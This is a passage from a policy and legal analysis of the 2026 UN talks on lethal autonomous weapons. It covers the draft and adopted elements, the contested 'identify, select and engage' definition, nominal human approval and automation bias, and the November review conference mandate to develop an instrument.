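| Process | Legal review of new weapons and of significant modifications | "should" |
| Process | Testing, training and measures against automation bias | "should" |
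| Process | Investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations | "must" |
| Limit on use | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | "should" |
| Limit on use | A way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a self-destruct mechanism | "should" |

Most of the duties repeat existing law, such as the ban on using indiscriminate weapons. The draft only recommends the limits that made the search for ten launchers safer, such as a smaller area or a shorter mission. It also only recommends legal reviews, although Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires them of states that have joined the protocol. The draft recommends them "in addition to" states' legal obligations. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, called for deleting that phrase because the coalition wanted the text to become legally binding.

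The duty to investigate is the firmest of the procedural duties, but the December draft does not require anyone to keep the targeting files and weapon logs that investigators would need.

The June version came closer to requiring records. It required a weapon's critical functions to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as Sari explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). He takes this to mean that a machine may be given a verification task only if the operator can anticipate how the weapon will perform and account afterwards for what it did. The operator could hardly give that account without some record of what the weapon had sensed.

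Both versions also called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari says this could mean that a person must answer for the assessment or that a person must carry out all of it. The second reading is close to the ICRC's view, but Sari rejects it because nobody can assess a vehicle that the weapon has not yet found.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair had raised a similar question in 2025, asking whether people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before a weapon selects its target. The adopted elements seem to allow this, since Italy described them as recognising control that people exercise "directly or indirectly". An officer who limits the search area before launch could therefore be exercising control without seeing any target.

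### What states removed in September

The UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held days after the adoption, records delegations' reactions to the result. The chair called it "monumental". The United States praised the agreed definition and the paragraphs on human judgement. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a revised draft circulated on 3 September, one day before the session ended.

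Several of the deletions concerned procedural safeguards. Ireland regretted the loss of the references to predictability, reliability and traceability, and of legal reviews after a weapon has been modified. Norway regretted the loss of a requirement that people authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or target parameters. Brazil complained that the group had diluted the prohibitions, in particular the one on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. It also said that every earlier version had mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, but the December version contains none of these words.

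Suppose an army retrains the software of its launcher-hunting weapon every month. The December draft called for a review of any update that significantly affected how the weapon selects targets. The adopted elements have no such provision, although an existing duty may still require the review. The United States said the group needed more time on reviews of modified weapons, so the deletion may not be permanent.

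According to Norway, the elements still recognise that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law, list some basic measures for keeping control, and call for reducing bias. The ICRC welcomed the statement that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but called the lack of specific guidance for those who develop and use the weapons "a missed opportunity".

The rule on legal reviews may have become firmer. The December draft only recommended these reviews, but in a UN transcript from the afternoon before the adoption, Türkiye lists the paragraph on them among those that use "must". Türkiye accepted the word on the understanding that it reflected existing obligations and created no new ones. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on its own reading the paragraph would not oblige it to follow the protocol's Article 36. Delegates were still finishing the text that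 evening, so the final wording may differ.

### Whether nominal approval takes a system outside the rules

These process rules apply only to systems that meet the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The June version defined such a system as weapons and technological components that together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator.

Suppose a drone circles over a district and finds a vehicle. It shows the operator a picture labelled "launcher" and fires if she presses a button within five seconds. Over a month, she approves all 400 vehicles it proposes. On a literal reading of the draft rules, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person intervened before every attack.

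A manufacturer could also use the three verbs to avoid the definition. Because they are joined by "and", human involvement in any one of the three actions might be enough to exclude a system. For instance, the operator could confirm the "launcher" labels while the software decided which of those vehicles to strike and then struck them. The manufacturer could then claim that a person had identified the targets.

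The experts argued about this wording for two years. They dropped "identify" in May 2025, restored it that December, and debated whether to join the verbs with "or". Sari doubts that "or" would help, because another paragraph already excludes systems that merely recognise and hit a target chosen by a person. In the Lieber Institute post, he recommends "selects and engages", with selection understood to include identification.

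That would stop a manufacturer from avoiding the definition by having someone confirm labels. It would not clearly cover the drone with the approval button, because the operator has nominally made the whole selection. Whether her approval counts would still depend on what "intervention" means.

According to the UN transcript, the chair offered another test before the adoption, explaining that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, not on its purpose or primary function. If the drone has a setting that lets it fire without the button, it appears to fall within the definition even when the operator approves every strike. By the same reasoning, a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode would be covered because it also has an automatic mode, unless states later exclude such defensive systems. But if engineers build the drone so that it cannot fire without the button, it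 appears to fall outside the definition, no matter how little attention the operator pays.

Nominal approval can therefore take a system outside the draft rules. Software like Lavender is even further outside them, because it proposes people as targets but has no weapon attached. The December draft recommends measures against automation bias for weapons that attack without individual approval, but not for systems whose operators approve one machine proposal after another, although the bias may matter most there.

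Article 57 still applies to these attacks. States could close the gap in the draft by counting an approval as intervention only when the operator has enough time and information to refuse. This would be difficult to verify, because an inspector can examine a drone to find out whether it has an automatic mode, but would need records of its use to learn how long operators looked at each picture. It might be easier to extend the rules on testing, training and automation bias to software that proposes targets, without calling it a weapon.

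The chair also distinguished between groups and classes of targets, much as the Pentagon's directive does. When a weapon is sent against a particular formation, people have chosen its targets, but a weapon sent against any launcher in the district still falls within the definition. Colombia wants future talks to build on the chair's statements as well as the report.

### The votes and negotiations of autumn 2026

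Support for a treaty had been growing for months. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the September report "significantly watered down" but said a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

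In October, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The ICRC says 163 states supported it, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Such resolutions do not bind states. A government could vote for an "instrument" without wanting a binding treaty, so the vote does not show that 163 states would accept one.

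The parties to the convention, who hold a review conference every five years, held their seventh in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaign organisations asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. They warned that the weapons could become entrenched in military practice if states waited.

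Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026), which cites the Associated Press. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, says Russia resisted stronger limits by drawing out the talks, and that the United States did not support binding rules either. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". The parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

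They reached agreement early on 21 November. The experts now have a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) adds that procedural disputes prevented the conference from formally reviewing the convention itself.

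The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries that expressed support for a treaty during the conference.

The mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the experts must now work on an instrument, not just its elements. Its scope may still favour states that oppose new prohibitions, since a text on applying and implementing existing law could consist largely of guidance. The conference president expected the talks to clarify which weapons existing law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

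### Prohibition or procedure

Russia maintains that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for additional prohibitions. At the preparatory meeting, it said human control helps ensure compliance but each state should decide how to exercise that control. It also argued that the weapons could reduce harm in war. The United States focused on clarifying how existing rules apply. It proposed a mandate of several years, subgroups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges on national practice.

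There are sound reasons to rely on existing law. Article 57 covers any attack, whatever the technology, while a detailed rule written for today's weapons may soon be out of date. Sari expects the division of work between people and machines to keep changing, and he would rather leave "appropriate human control" undefined than define it poorly.

But general rules protect civilians only if national procedures apply them well. Few countries are known to review their new weapons, and the Pentagon can waive its senior review. Austria fears that a mixture of national approaches will undermine the law. Allies and investigators would also judge a weapon more easily against a common standard than against a procedure that a country can change or keep secret.

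Treaty supporters want legal limits on autonomous weapons as well as better procedures. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), for example, seeks to ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest.

The two sides are closer on unpredictable weapons than they appear. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) says that the draft prohibition reflects the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A state that accepts existing law should have little reason to oppose the prohibition, yet it was dropped in September.

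A ban of this kind would still depend on testing, because no one can say how predictable a weapon is until engineers have tested it. If they still cannot establish after thousands of trials how the weapon will behave in a town, repeating the legal review or adding a signature will not make it acceptable there.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new law. The ICRC proposes to prohibit any autonomous weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", regardless of its test results. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of violations, including against fighters who are wounded or surrendering. The weapon might also break the rule against denying quarter, which prohibits fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

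An army could cite an automatic gun that guards a fenced minefield where no civilians ever go. The gun would have little trouble distinguishing civilians from soldiers, since only soldiers would be there. But it would still have to detect when an attacker was wounded or trying to surrender. A supervisor who saw the attacker in time could stop the gun from shooting him, but otherwise could not. If the army instead required a person to approve every shot, the gun would no longer be choosing its own targets, and the ban would probably not affect it.

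Opponents of a ban can reply that software may one day recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier, in which case an absolute ban could lead to more deaths.

The ICRC makes two further arguments that would hold even if the software improved. Police might use the same weapons, although human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or copy them, and software that recognised people better would make the weapons more useful to them. These arguments, together with the difficulty of recognising surrender, make the case for a ban stronger for weapons that target people than for those that target radars or missiles.

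A ban would also have to include the states that build these weapons. Singapore told the preparatory meeting that a treaty without the states most capable of developing and using such weapons would hardly be effective. But if negotiators wait for every major military power to agree, any one of those powers can use the consensus rule to delay the rules indefinitely.

Switzerland and Norway are open to combining binding rules with non-binding guidance. States could, for example, ban autonomous weapons that target people and issue guidance on testing, training and records for other autonomous weapons. Russia would probably still object to the ban. The guidance might be easier to agree on, but a state that ignored it would break the law only if an existing legal duty required the same step.
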